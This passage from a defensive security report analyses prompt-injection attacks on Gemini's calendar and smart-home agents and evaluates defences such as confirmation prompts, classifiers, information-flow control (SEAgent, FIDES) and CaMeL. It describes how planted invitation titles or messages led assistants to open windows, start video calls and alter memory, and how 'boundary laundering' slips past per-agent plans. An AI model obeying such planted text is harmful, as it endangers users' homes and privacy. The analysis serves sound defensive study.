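Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) appeared in June 2025, while the calendar attacks were still confidential. It describes five measures:

- Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, scan emails and files for planted instructions.
- Reminders placed around the content tell the main model to keep to the user's task.
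- A filter removes suspicious links.
- Some actions require the user's confirmation.
- A notice tells the user when one of these defences has blocked something.

In its full response to Nassi and colleagues, Google says that confirmation now covers risky operations involving "Workspace data, cross-application interactions, or device control". As worded, this includes the deleted event, the Zoom call and the window. Google also reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and reports that the defences held, but it gives no figures.

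According to Gavish, confirmation, link filtering and limits on chaining tools together are settings in a central policy engine, so Google's staff can change them quickly when a new attack appears. Retraining the classifiers takes longer. Google generates variants of the attack and trains on those so that the classifiers learn more than one wording. Its own testers also look for new attacks, but the process still starts with an attack somebody has found.

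Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes another layer, the Action Safety Agent, which sits between the model that plans the work and the web and app tools. Before an action changes anything, this agent compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. If the action has real-world impact, the agent asks the user to confirm, even if the user has told Gemini always to allow that tool. Google's example involves an electricity bill. The post doesn't specify whether opening a window counts as real-world impact, but presumably it does.

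### When a confirmation helps

Asking the user has one large advantage over looking for suspicious text, because it shouldn't depend on how the invitation is worded. If opening a window always requires approval, a clever title and a crude one lead to the same question. In a good example from Google's 2025 post, the user asks Gemini to delete everything on Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events it found before asking whether to go ahead. Someone who had only said "thanks" and then saw that list would know something was wrong.

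The question has to name the real action. "Open the living-room window?" gives the user something to refuse, whereas "Shall I continue?" doesn't.

A confirmation prompt also has to reach the user through a channel the attacker can't write to. A chat window is a poor choice because the model writes most of what appears there, and the attacker's text is in the model's context. A safer design would have ordinary code fill in the device and action from the tool call and show the prompt in a separate dialog.

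Finally, confirmation prompts have to be rare enough that people read them. Nassi and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation whenever an operation involves external data. Suppose a user asks about the calendar every morning and then asks the assistant to turn on the kitchen lights. The event titles are still in the context, so under a strict reading of this rule, the user would have to approve turning on the lights every day. After a month of this, the user may well approve opening a window without noticing the difference.

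Google seems to have the same worry. In its account of the Action Safety Agent, it writes that Gemini shouldn't interrupt users during routine research, and it reserves confirmation for high-impact actions. Users are then more likely to pay attention to each prompt, but any action Google ranks below the threshold goes ahead without one. Operating the boiler could plausibly fall on either side of that threshold.

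Gavish counts confirmation among Google's deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules. A fixed rule does trigger the confirmation prompt, but the user's response to it is not deterministic.

Google also does not promise that the confirmation prompt will always appear. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before it buys anything, but Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that a malicious instruction could tell the agent to place an order without the user's confirmation. *Android's Agentic Future* also says that Google is still building new safeguards against prompt injection on Android.

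Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, which doesn't require the user to answer a question but works only if someone is watching the screen. They left it out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Another suggestion is a button that reverses an action. It would close a window, but it couldn't take back what a stranger had seen on a video call.

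### What link checks catch

Gemini doesn't load images from external URLs, which blocks one known way of leaking data without the user clicking anything. It also replaces suspicious links in its answers with a note saying it removed them. These measures target phishing and data leaks like the one that exposed event titles in the calendar study.

Link checks can't stop the window attack, because a command to the home agent contains no link. They are also poorly suited to the video call attack, where the danger comes from who is waiting in the meeting. A reputation check assesses the site, and Zoom is not a dangerous site.

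The newer version relies less on judging individual links. Fixed rules outside the model now restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to because, according to Google, "no detector catches every injection attempt". The wording of an invitation can't change these rules. However, rules strict enough to stop leaks will probably also block some harmless booking and tracking links.

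### What detectors catch

A classifier catches text that resembles the attacks it was trained on. It can run before the main model sees the text, usually without the user noticing.

When a detector does find something, its response can cause the user considerable trouble. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may show a warning, leave the suspicious content out of its answer or give no answer at all. Leaving out a spam email is harmless, but the user could miss a real appointment that is left out. If the assistant refuses to answer, a stranger who can send invitations can stop the user from getting a summary of the week, which is a nuisance even though the attack fails to open the window.

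False alarms are hard to avoid because real attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight web pages per million. A classifier that caught all eight and wrongly flagged only one harmless page in a thousand would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight correct detections. Calendars will have different rates, but the problem is similar. When Google (2026) searched the web for planted instructions, most of its simple matches were harmless, many of them research papers and articles about prompt injection, and it had to use Gemini to sort through them. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

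Detectors do worse against attackers who adapt. SecurityWeek reports that in Google DeepMind's tests of defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

Nassi and colleagues propose adding simple rules that involve no machine learning. One would check an agent's output against a list of offensive words, and another would look for the @ sign, which people use to call up a particular agent in Gemini. Such rules take little compute, and tricks designed to confuse a machine-learning model are less likely to work on them, but they are narrow. The word list might have stopped the abusive speech, but it would also stop Gemini from reading out a rude email the user wanted to hear. The @ sign appears in every email address, including those of meeting invitees, so a rule that simply looked for it would flag much of an ordinary calendar.

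### Comparing the action with and without the invitation

The most interesting detection idea in the Gemini study, which Nassi and colleagues call A/B testing, is to check the effect of outside data rather than its wording. The assistant determines what it would do with the outside data in its context, then simulates the same session without that data. If the outcomes differ, it asks the user to confirm.

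In the window case, the user says "thanks". When the calendar events are in the context, the orchestrator responds by sending a command to the home agent. Without them, nothing prompts it to act, so comparing the two outputs exposes the attack however the stranger worded the event title.

Nassi and colleagues also list this comparison as a defence against abusive speech and spam, but removing the events will change any answer to "what are my next events?" A workable version would have to compare only the tool calls and ignore the reply's text, so it would no longer catch abuse.

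Some legitimate requests, such as warming the house before the first guest arrives, would also fail the test because the action should depend on the calendar. The method can detect that outside text influenced an action, but not whether the user wanted that influence. Language models' outputs also vary between runs, which could produce differences unrelated to an attack. The assistant must also do much of its work twice, which adds expense and possibly delay.

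Because the comparison ends in a confirmation prompt, it also has the weaknesses of those prompts. Its main benefit would be to make them rarer, since users would see one only when outside text has changed what the assistant does.

Google has begun offering businesses a related check that doesn't need a second run. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a preview in which a separate model checks each proposed tool call against the user's request and the company's written rules. In Google's example, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The model blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it and no rule allows it.

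A Google engineer warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary" because the judge is a language model, and recommends a trial run before companies enforce them. The judge also bases its decision partly on the conversation, so it has to distinguish the user's text from other text. The automatic reviewer that He and colleagues tested on Codex failed because it treated a stranger's text as the user's.

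### The window opens again

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (3 June 2026) describes what happened when Or Yair, one of the calendar study's three authors, tested Google's fixes. He worked mainly with Gemini's voice assistant on Android and used a message instead of a calendar invitation. Gemini can read a phone's notifications to the user, so anyone who could send the victim a text, WhatsApp or Slack message could get words into the assistant's context.

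The fixes helped. Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old method, in which a polite reply triggers a planted instruction. But he could get a user to approve an action without understanding what they were approving.

That was enough to bring back most of the earlier results. Gemini again operated connected windows, boilers and lights, launched Zoom and streamed video from the phone. Yair also went further than the calendar study by getting Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages. SafeBreach had been unable to reach these lasting features with the older method and suspected that Google guarded them more strictly, but apparent consent from the user unlocked them.

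Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. Google treated it as a high priority and confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it. Google made the change on its servers, so users had nothing to install. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique in real attacks. It adds that people who want more protection can disconnect Gemini's Utilities app or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications.

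Like the calendar study, this one shows that an attack worked but doesn't measure how often. It is strong evidence against relying on confirmation alone, because the attacker obtained the user's approval. Google confirmed that its fix was a better detector, so it remains unclear whether the approval step would hold if another message got past that detector. The Action Safety Agent might help, since a request to hear notifications has nothing to do with windows, but Google has published no results for that case.

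### How often current models give in

Model developers have started to publish figures on how well their models resist planted instructions, and the latest are much better than those of a year ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over the queries in its internal test. Failures fell from about 38 per thousand queries to about two. OpenAI generated the attacks with an automated system that it also uses to train its models, so Astra may have been trained on similar attacks.

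Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did even better on one test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The model did slightly worse in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these results with older ones from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

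| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 browser environments, before safeguards, per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
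| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 10 attempts | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 63% | The Decoder |

The rows can't be read as a ranking. VentureBeat warns against comparing OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's, because one company tested known attacks on a single surface and the other used an attacker that adapted during testing. Even the two browser results for Claude may differ in whether extra safeguards were switched on.

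Those safeguards can stop most of the attacks that a model would let through, but adding a detector doesn't guarantee much protection. In Anthropic's own browser tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 7.6% with the company's original safeguards, and 1.4% with an improved set.

None of these figures is for Gemini, and none involves operating a window. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 describes prompt injection as something the company mitigates but gives no attack success rate. Gavish describes tests that compare attacks with and without each defence but doesn't publish the results. Homeowners therefore can't look up how often the assistant that controls their boiler would follow an attacker's instructions.

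### Why one per cent is still a lot

Suppose a defence stops 99% of planted instructions. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63$$

With Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, the same calculation gives about 19%.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. If they were, the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt against Opus 4.5 would imply at least one success about 38% of the time in ten attempts and about 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is presumably because a model that has resisted one version of an attack is likely to resist similar ones.

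A hundred strange invitations on one person's calendar would also be hard to miss. The risk is greater when the attacker spreads the attempts over many people, because each victim sees only one odd event. If 10,000 recipients each ask their assistant about a calendar containing one planted title, a failure rate of 0.21% means that about 21 assistants will follow the planted instruction. Few of those 21 people will have motorised windows, but all of them will have appointment details that an attacker could steal.

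A stalker or former partner has only one target, so they can't make up for a low success rate by attacking many people. But they can test different wordings on their own account, at the risk that Google notices, and then send only the one that worked. Published success rates average over many attacks, including many failed ones, so they may understate the danger from someone who tests attacks first.

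## Can rules on information flow block it?

Information-flow control tracks where text came from and restricts what an assistant may do after reading it. Unlike a detector, it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the invitation. An invitation's title that no classifier would flag still came from outside the account, so a rule that keeps outside text from influencing smart windows still applies.

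### Two rules from the 1970s

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the MITRE Corporation, devised the best-known rule for secrecy in 1973. Under it, a program may not read information above its clearance, and a program that handles secrets may not write to places where people with a lower clearance could read them. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed this model to protect integrity, meaning how far one can trust data or a program. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or change anything more trustworthy. His "low-water mark" policy lets a program read anything, but its trust level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

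Bell and LaPadula's rule wouldn't stop an attacker from opening the window, because the command goes to a device the user owns and needn't contain any secrets. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that a confidentiality rule limits what an attacker can extract, but untrusted text can still influence which tools the agent calls.

Biba's model does cover the window case, because a stranger's event title is less trustworthy than a command to the home should be. His strict policy would be impractical, since an assistant trusted to operate windows could never read a calendar containing invitations. Under the low-water mark policy, the assistant could read out the week's events but could not operate the windows afterwards until it started afresh. David C passes on a similar rule of thumb about lowering a model's privileges.

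### Labels and paths in SEAgent

SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' defence, draws on both models. Someone first labels every tool with five attributes. The last two columns show the labels for two tools from the appendix, one that reads Google Calendar events and one that schedules an action on a Google Home device.

| Attribute | Possible values | Reading the calendar | Scheduling a home device |
|---|---|---|---|
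| Object: what the tool works on | Local, external, physical | External | Physical |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity: how serious the effect is | Low, moderate, high | High | High |
| Integrity: whether the output may contain malicious text | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |
| Privacy of the output | General, personal | Personal | General |

Human annotators and OpenAI's o1 model labelled the tools separately and agreed on all ten values here. The home tool is labelled trusted because it returns only the result of the operation.

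While the assistant works, SEAgent keeps a graph of who has passed information to whom. Users, agents, tools and databases are the nodes, and each transfer adds an arrow. When an agent asks for a tool, SEAgent adds the call to the graph and looks for forbidden paths before running it. Its main rule denies the call if a path leads from tool A to tool B and all of these hold:

- A is external and its output is unfiltered.
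- B writes or executes.
- B has moderate or high sensitivity.

The published rules never use the value "physical". They treat opening a window like any other sensitive action, although a developer could write a stricter rule for physical tools.

### From the calendar to the window

In the window case, the path runs from the calendar tool through the calendar agent, the orchestrator and the home agent to the home tool. With the labels above, both ends meet the conditions, so SEAgent should block the call and warn the user. It can do this without detecting that the title is an attack or determining why the orchestrator issued the command.

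The rule describes the path as "tool, anything, tool", with a wildcard in the middle. Ji and colleagues write that wildcards also cover indirect routes, which suggests that one wildcard can stand for any number of agents. But the algorithm in their appendix compares the pattern only with paths of the same length, here three nodes, and Gemini's path has five. If the algorithm is taken literally, the rule would catch a single agent that both reads the calendar and opens windows, but miss the arrangement in which the attack worked. The researchers presumably intended the broader meaning, which a developer could easily implement.

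Whether the rule would block the video call depends on the label given to the tool that opens the link. In that attack the utilities agent opens a link, and the closest tool in the appendix sends a web browser to an address. Human annotators labelled it an executing tool of moderate sensitivity, which the rule would block, but the o1 model labelled it a reading tool of low sensitivity, which the rule would allow. Ji and colleagues used the human labels in their tests, and they cite this tool as a reason for people to check the model's labels.

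### When the user only says "thanks"

The path just described spans two of the user's messages. SEAgent treats each message and the work that follows from it as a separate round. After each round, it clears the graph and the agents' contexts.

If only the contexts were cleared, a web search in one round and an unrelated photo request in the next would look connected in the graph, and SEAgent would raise a false alarm. If only the graph were cleared, an instruction could stay in the context until the next message with no record of its origin. The calendar attacks used this kind of delay.

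Clearing both would leave the assistant with no memory of the conversation, so SEAgent adds a component called SEMemory, which stores every user message and tool result with its origin. When a new message arrives, a separate language model selects the stored items that seem relevant. SEAgent copies those items into the new context unchanged and redraws the arrows from the tools that produced them.

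Suppose the user now says "thanks". If the memory model selects nothing, the planted title isn't in the context and can't influence anything. If it selects the calendar result, the arrow from the calendar returns too, and the rule blocks the window command. The attacker's text could sway the selection, since the memory model has to read it, but the model outputs only the numbers of the items it selects, so it can't return the text without its label.

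This design handles delayed triggering well, but it fits a hierarchy like Gemini's less neatly. Each agent has its own memory, and the formal description covers messages from users, results from tools and text from databases, but not messages from other agents. Gemini's orchestrator receives the calendar titles from the calendar agent, so the design, taken literally, would make it discard them after one round. That would keep the window shut, but the orchestrator would need to have the calendar read again to answer a follow-up such as "where is the second one?" A developer who added agents' messages to the memory would have to keep the original tool's label on them. Otherwise the restored path would begin at the calendar agent, which the developer has probably marked as trusted, and no rule would match.

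### Allowed unless a rule forbids it

When no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, which is the reverse of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Allowing calls by default makes the system easier to adopt, because nobody has to list every harmless combination of tools in advance, but a wrong label or a gap in a rule then allows a call that should have been blocked.

For one of their benchmarks, for example, the researchers labelled the tool that looks up meetings as local, with unfiltered output. The main rule applies only when the first tool is external. If a phone stored a stranger's invitation locally and the assistant read it through a tool with these labels, the rule wouldn't apply, and the invitation's text could influence the benchmark's timed switch, a physical tool of high sensitivity. Someone who noticed this gap could close it by removing the word "external"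 from the rule.

A safer default for a home would deny any physical action after the assistant has read unfiltered text, unless a rule allows it. This would protect newly connected devices before anyone writes rules for them. But users would see more refusals, at least until the developer works out which combinations people need.

### What the tests measured

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates each tool behind its own model. They used two collections of planted instructions, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent has 80 tools, including home devices and locks. AgentDojo has 74, for office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. The table gives attack success rates.

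| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, physical harm, text in a tool's output | 21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, physical harm, text in a database the agent consults | 80.00% | 4.71% or 54.55%, depending on which part reads it | 0% |
| AgentDojo, all four areas | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

SEAgent also scored 0% in every other category. This is a strong result, but a rule that ignores wording should stop every attack that its labels and paths cover, so the zeros mainly confirm that the labels and rules fit the attacks in these benchmarks. They don't show how well the system would resist an attacker who studied the rules and looked for a path they don't cover.

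The researchers used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks and 52 tools, to test whether the rules interfered with ordinary work. They merged each conversation into a single request.

| | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
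| False alarms, one-tool tasks | None possible | 5.26% | 0% |
| False alarms, two-tool tasks | None possible | 18.31% | 0% |
| False alarms, three or more tools | None possible | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent was clearly easier to work with than IsolateGPT. It raised only two false alarms, both when the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or registering an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real product. That would stop these false alarms but also remove the protection against malicious text on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

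A home assistant would probably raise more false alarms than these rates suggest. API-Bank's tools for looking up meetings and reminders are labelled local, so the main rule never applies to a task that starts from them. With Google Calendar labelled external, every request that uses an event to control the heating would trigger the rule.

SEMemory was switched off in that test. In another version with SEMemory on, correct calls averaged 68.29%, against 72.97% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, they fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Results improved on tasks with three or more tools, so part of the drop may be chance, but it is large enough to justify another test.

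The researchers also ran SEAgent on teams of five and nine agents that handled mortgages and travel. They switched the rules off for these runs because the simulated tools lacked the details needed for labelling. SEAgent met the users' goals about as often as an unprotected team, or more often. Nobody has yet measured how often the rules would obstruct a multi-agent assistant like Gemini.

### Keeping the text away from the planner

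FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches labels to individual pieces of data. Each piece is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and it also has a confidentiality label. When an agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label. A trusted request combined with a stranger's title is therefore untrusted:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

In the strictest version, a tool call with real consequences may run only if the combined label is trusted:

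$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \mathbf{T}$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the choice of tool, and $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments. Once Gemini had read out a stranger's event title, the user's "thanks" could no longer trigger the command to open the window, because the orchestrator would be choosing the tool in an untrusted context. This is Biba's low-water mark applied to a conversation, and it has the same drawback, since a genuine request to "turn on the kitchen lights" would fail too.

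A label can also list everyone who might have written the data, and when two pieces of data are combined, their lists are merged. A household could then accept only commands influenced solely by people who live there. This would let a partner's calendar entry affect the heating but block a stranger's, which would suit most families but give no protection against a hostile partner.

FIDES avoids many unnecessary refusals by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the component that chooses the agent's next action. The planner receives only the name of a variable holding the text, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the text needs summarising, a separate model with no tools writes the summary and stores it in another variable. The planner may also open a variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted.

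Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Without enforcement, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With enforcement, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

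| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four areas drops from about 84% to 42% when the ordinary planner has to obey the rules, and FIDES raises it to 50%. That is still a large loss, but better models reduce it, because part of it comes from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

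Other failures are by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much like telling Claude to "take care of" whatever is on the calendar. A system that tracks integrity should refuse these requests, or at least ask the user first.

One of the successes is more worrying. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and the agent did so because it judged a large amount suspicious. This broke no rule because the researchers had marked a field as untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it, which covered the transaction's subject but not its amount. But an outsider may be able to choose the amount of a payment, just as the sender of an invitation chooses the meeting's time as well as its title.

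### Heating the house before the last meeting ends

Suppose the user says, "heat the house before my last meeting ends". The assistant has to use the calendar to control the boiler, which SEAgent's main rule forbids. The boiler attack follows the same path between the same tools. The user asked for only one of the two, but the rule doesn't depend on that context, which Siu and colleagues emphasise.

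Denying the action is safe, and the user can still check the calendar and say "heat the house by six". Having to do this is a small nuisance on any one day, but it removes much of the reason for connecting the calendar to the home.

A SEAgent rule can keep the feature by prompting the user instead of denying the call. The prompt shows the path and briefly explains the risk, and the user can refuse, allow the action once or always allow that pattern. Someone who makes this request every day will be tempted to always allow it, which creates a permanent exception for the path. The exception seems to apply no matter who wrote the event, so it would also allow the boiler attack. It might even cover the window if one tool controls every device in the home, as the Google Home tool in the appendix appears to. SEAgent's rule language can check a tool's arguments, so a developer could limit the exception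 to the boiler.

**Passing only a time** avoids the question altogether. With a design like FIDES, it could work as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request and decides to fetch today's events and then schedule the boiler. It has not seen any event yet.
2. The calendar tool puts the events in a variable.
3. Ordinary code finds the latest end time among them.
4. The heating tool receives that time. The device and the temperature come from the user's request or settings.

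A planted title never reaches the planner, and the heating tool accepts nothing but a time. Costa and colleagues include the type of a value in its label, because a yes or no carries less information than free text and leaves less room for instructions. If the boiler can start at any quarter-hour, there are 96 possible values in a day, so the calendar can pass on at most

$$\log_2 96 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

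That is enough to choose when the heating comes on, but the heating tool can do nothing with it to the window.

| | The heating request | A planted command to open a window | What an outsider can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Fails | Fails | Nothing in the home |
| Ask | Works if the user agrees | Fails if the user refuses | Anything the user approves |
| Pass only a time | Works | Fails | When the heating starts |

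The strict version of the FIDES rule would block even the time, because a stranger may have influenced it. The developer therefore has to allow an untrusted value in that one argument while still requiring a trusted choice of tool and device. A stranger could then keep the house cold all evening by sending an invitation to a meeting that ends at eleven at night. Counting only meetings the user has accepted would prevent most of this.

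Restricting a value's type limits how much information gets through, but even a yes or no can do harm. When a user says "if the cleaner is coming today, unlock the door", the calendar supplies only a yes or no, and a false yes could let a burglar in. Costa and colleagues consider a yes or no unlikely to lead to prompt injection, which seems right for the planner's behaviour in general but doesn't make this request safe. Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance. A homeowner asked the assistant to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Planted text in the message supplied the attacker's ID in the right form, and the assistant gave the attacker access instead.

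Typed values are therefore better suited to controlling the boiler than the lock, and the assistant should still ask the user before operating the lock. Typed values also haven't been properly tested. Costa and colleagues left the mechanism that enforces types out of the planner they evaluated because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

### Rules without tracking

Labelling every tool and tracing every value is a lot of work, and Meta proposed a simpler rule in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. It lists three properties:

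- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of them within one session. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions should require a person's approval or another reliable check.

Gemini had all three in the window case. It had read a stranger's invitation, had access to the calendar and the home, and could change the window's state. The rule would therefore have correctly required supervision. A developer can also apply the rule with a short checklist before writing any code for labels.

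The rule considers only what the agent could do in a session, so even adjusting the heating would need approval. Starting a new session after reading the calendar would help, for much the same reason that SEAgent clears its contexts, but the assistant would lose events it might need for the next request. The developer must also decide what counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads web pages and switches a lamp might have only two of the rule's three properties, but gain the third when the owner connects motorised shutters.

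Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", also from 2025, is similar but covers only data theft. Its three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three send the data out, and removing any one prevents the theft. The trifecta describes the leak of event titles well.

Like Bell and LaPadula's rule, the trifecta is about secrecy, so it doesn't cover the attack that opens the window. A physical action needs only untrusted content and a tool that operates something. If a developer removes the assistant's ability to open links or send messages, the event titles can no longer leak that way, but a planted title can still make the assistant open the window. Removing access to private data wouldn't help either, since the attacker doesn't need any.

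The trifecta only partly covers the video call. Opening the link is a form of external communication, so a developer who removed that ability because of the trifecta would also stop the call. But the private material is the live picture from the camera, which Gemini never had access to, so a review that listed only the data the assistant could read would miss it.

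## Can fixed plans and checks on each call block it?

SEAgent and FIDES track outside text through the assistant and restrict what it may do after that text arrives. Before the assistant reads any outside text, a developer can also fix which tools it will call, so that a planted title cannot add a command. Or the developer can let the model propose any call and have a short program accept or refuse each one before it runs.

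### A program written before anything is read

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes the plan first. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model has authority but doesn't see outside text and another sees the text but has no authority. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together:

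1. The planner, a "privileged" model, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see what the tools return.
2. The reader, a "quarantined" model, handles outside text, for example by picking a name out of an email. It has no tools, and its output goes into a variable.
3. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. For every value, it records where the value came from and who may read it.

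The interpreter can also apply policies. A policy is a short function that receives a proposed tool call, its arguments and the records attached to them, and returns "allow" or "deny".

If the user asks "what are my next events?", the planner might write something like this:

```
events = list_events(days=7)
answer = reader("List these events for the user", events)
return answer
```

The program contains no call to the home agent because the request has nothing to do with the home. The planner has already finished when the calendar tool returns the stranger's title, which the interpreter stores in a variable. The title may still fool the reader, but the reader can only write a bad answer, such as one that leaves out an appointment or recommends a dubious investment. CaMeL would therefore stop the window from opening in the calendar study, but not necessarily the spam and abusive speech.

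*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The program may contain branches, and outside text may affect which one runs, so a false entry about the cleaner's visit could still unlock the door. The paper calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a violation, because the user's request already included that possibility.

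### What happens at "thanks"?

A safe first program isn't enough, because the calendar attacks took effect only after the user sent a second message. When the user says "thanks", the planner has to write another program or decide that none is needed. If it sees only the user's two messages, nothing in them calls for operating a device. But a developer who wants the conversation to flow naturally may also give it the assistant's previous answer, which contains the event titles. The planner would then read the stranger's text, though it is the one model that is never supposed to see it.

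Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that when an agent keeps a history between calls, earlier exchanges may contain outputs derived from untrusted data, and that developers should keep these outputs out of the context of later calls. A calendar assistant would therefore store its previous answer as a variable. If the user then asked "where is the second one?", the planner could write a program that passes the variable to the reader, without seeing its contents. This is less convenient than an ordinary chat history, but without something like it, CaMeL's guarantee covers only the first turn.

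### Several agents with a plan each

Gemini also divides its work among agents, and giving each agent its own planner and reader doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, showed this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the orchestrator to summarize some job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction, and the orchestrator passed the summary to a notification agent.

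The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, and that agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". It resembles the relabelling that He and colleagues found in coding agents.

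Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents that includes a tool with untrusted output, some request will let outside text shape an agent's program. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool's result and can ask an agent to use one tool's result in calling another.

The window attack, as filmed, wouldn't reach the home agent, because the orchestrator's program would never call that agent. An attack might reach it if the user's request involved both services. For example, if the user says "set the heating to suit tomorrow's meetings", the orchestrator could send the home agent a sentence containing the meeting titles, and the home agent's planner would read them as part of its instructions.

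The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads. The other carries data, which the planner can refer to by variable name but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the heating example, the home agent's planner would read "set the heating using the meetings in this variable" without seeing the meeting titles.

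They tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator shares the work among two to four other agents. The table gives attack success rates from 949 trials for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
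| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL on the individual agents used boundary laundering. Only about nine did, so the benchmark shows that the weakness is real but probably doesn't show how common it would be in a product that constantly passes calendar text between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but this reflects the age of the attacks more than the model's strength, and the researchers warn against reading it as general robustness.

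All of these tests ran without policies, so the fixed programs alone provided the protection. This also suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks can succeed just by changing a value in a call the user wanted.

### The price of planning blind

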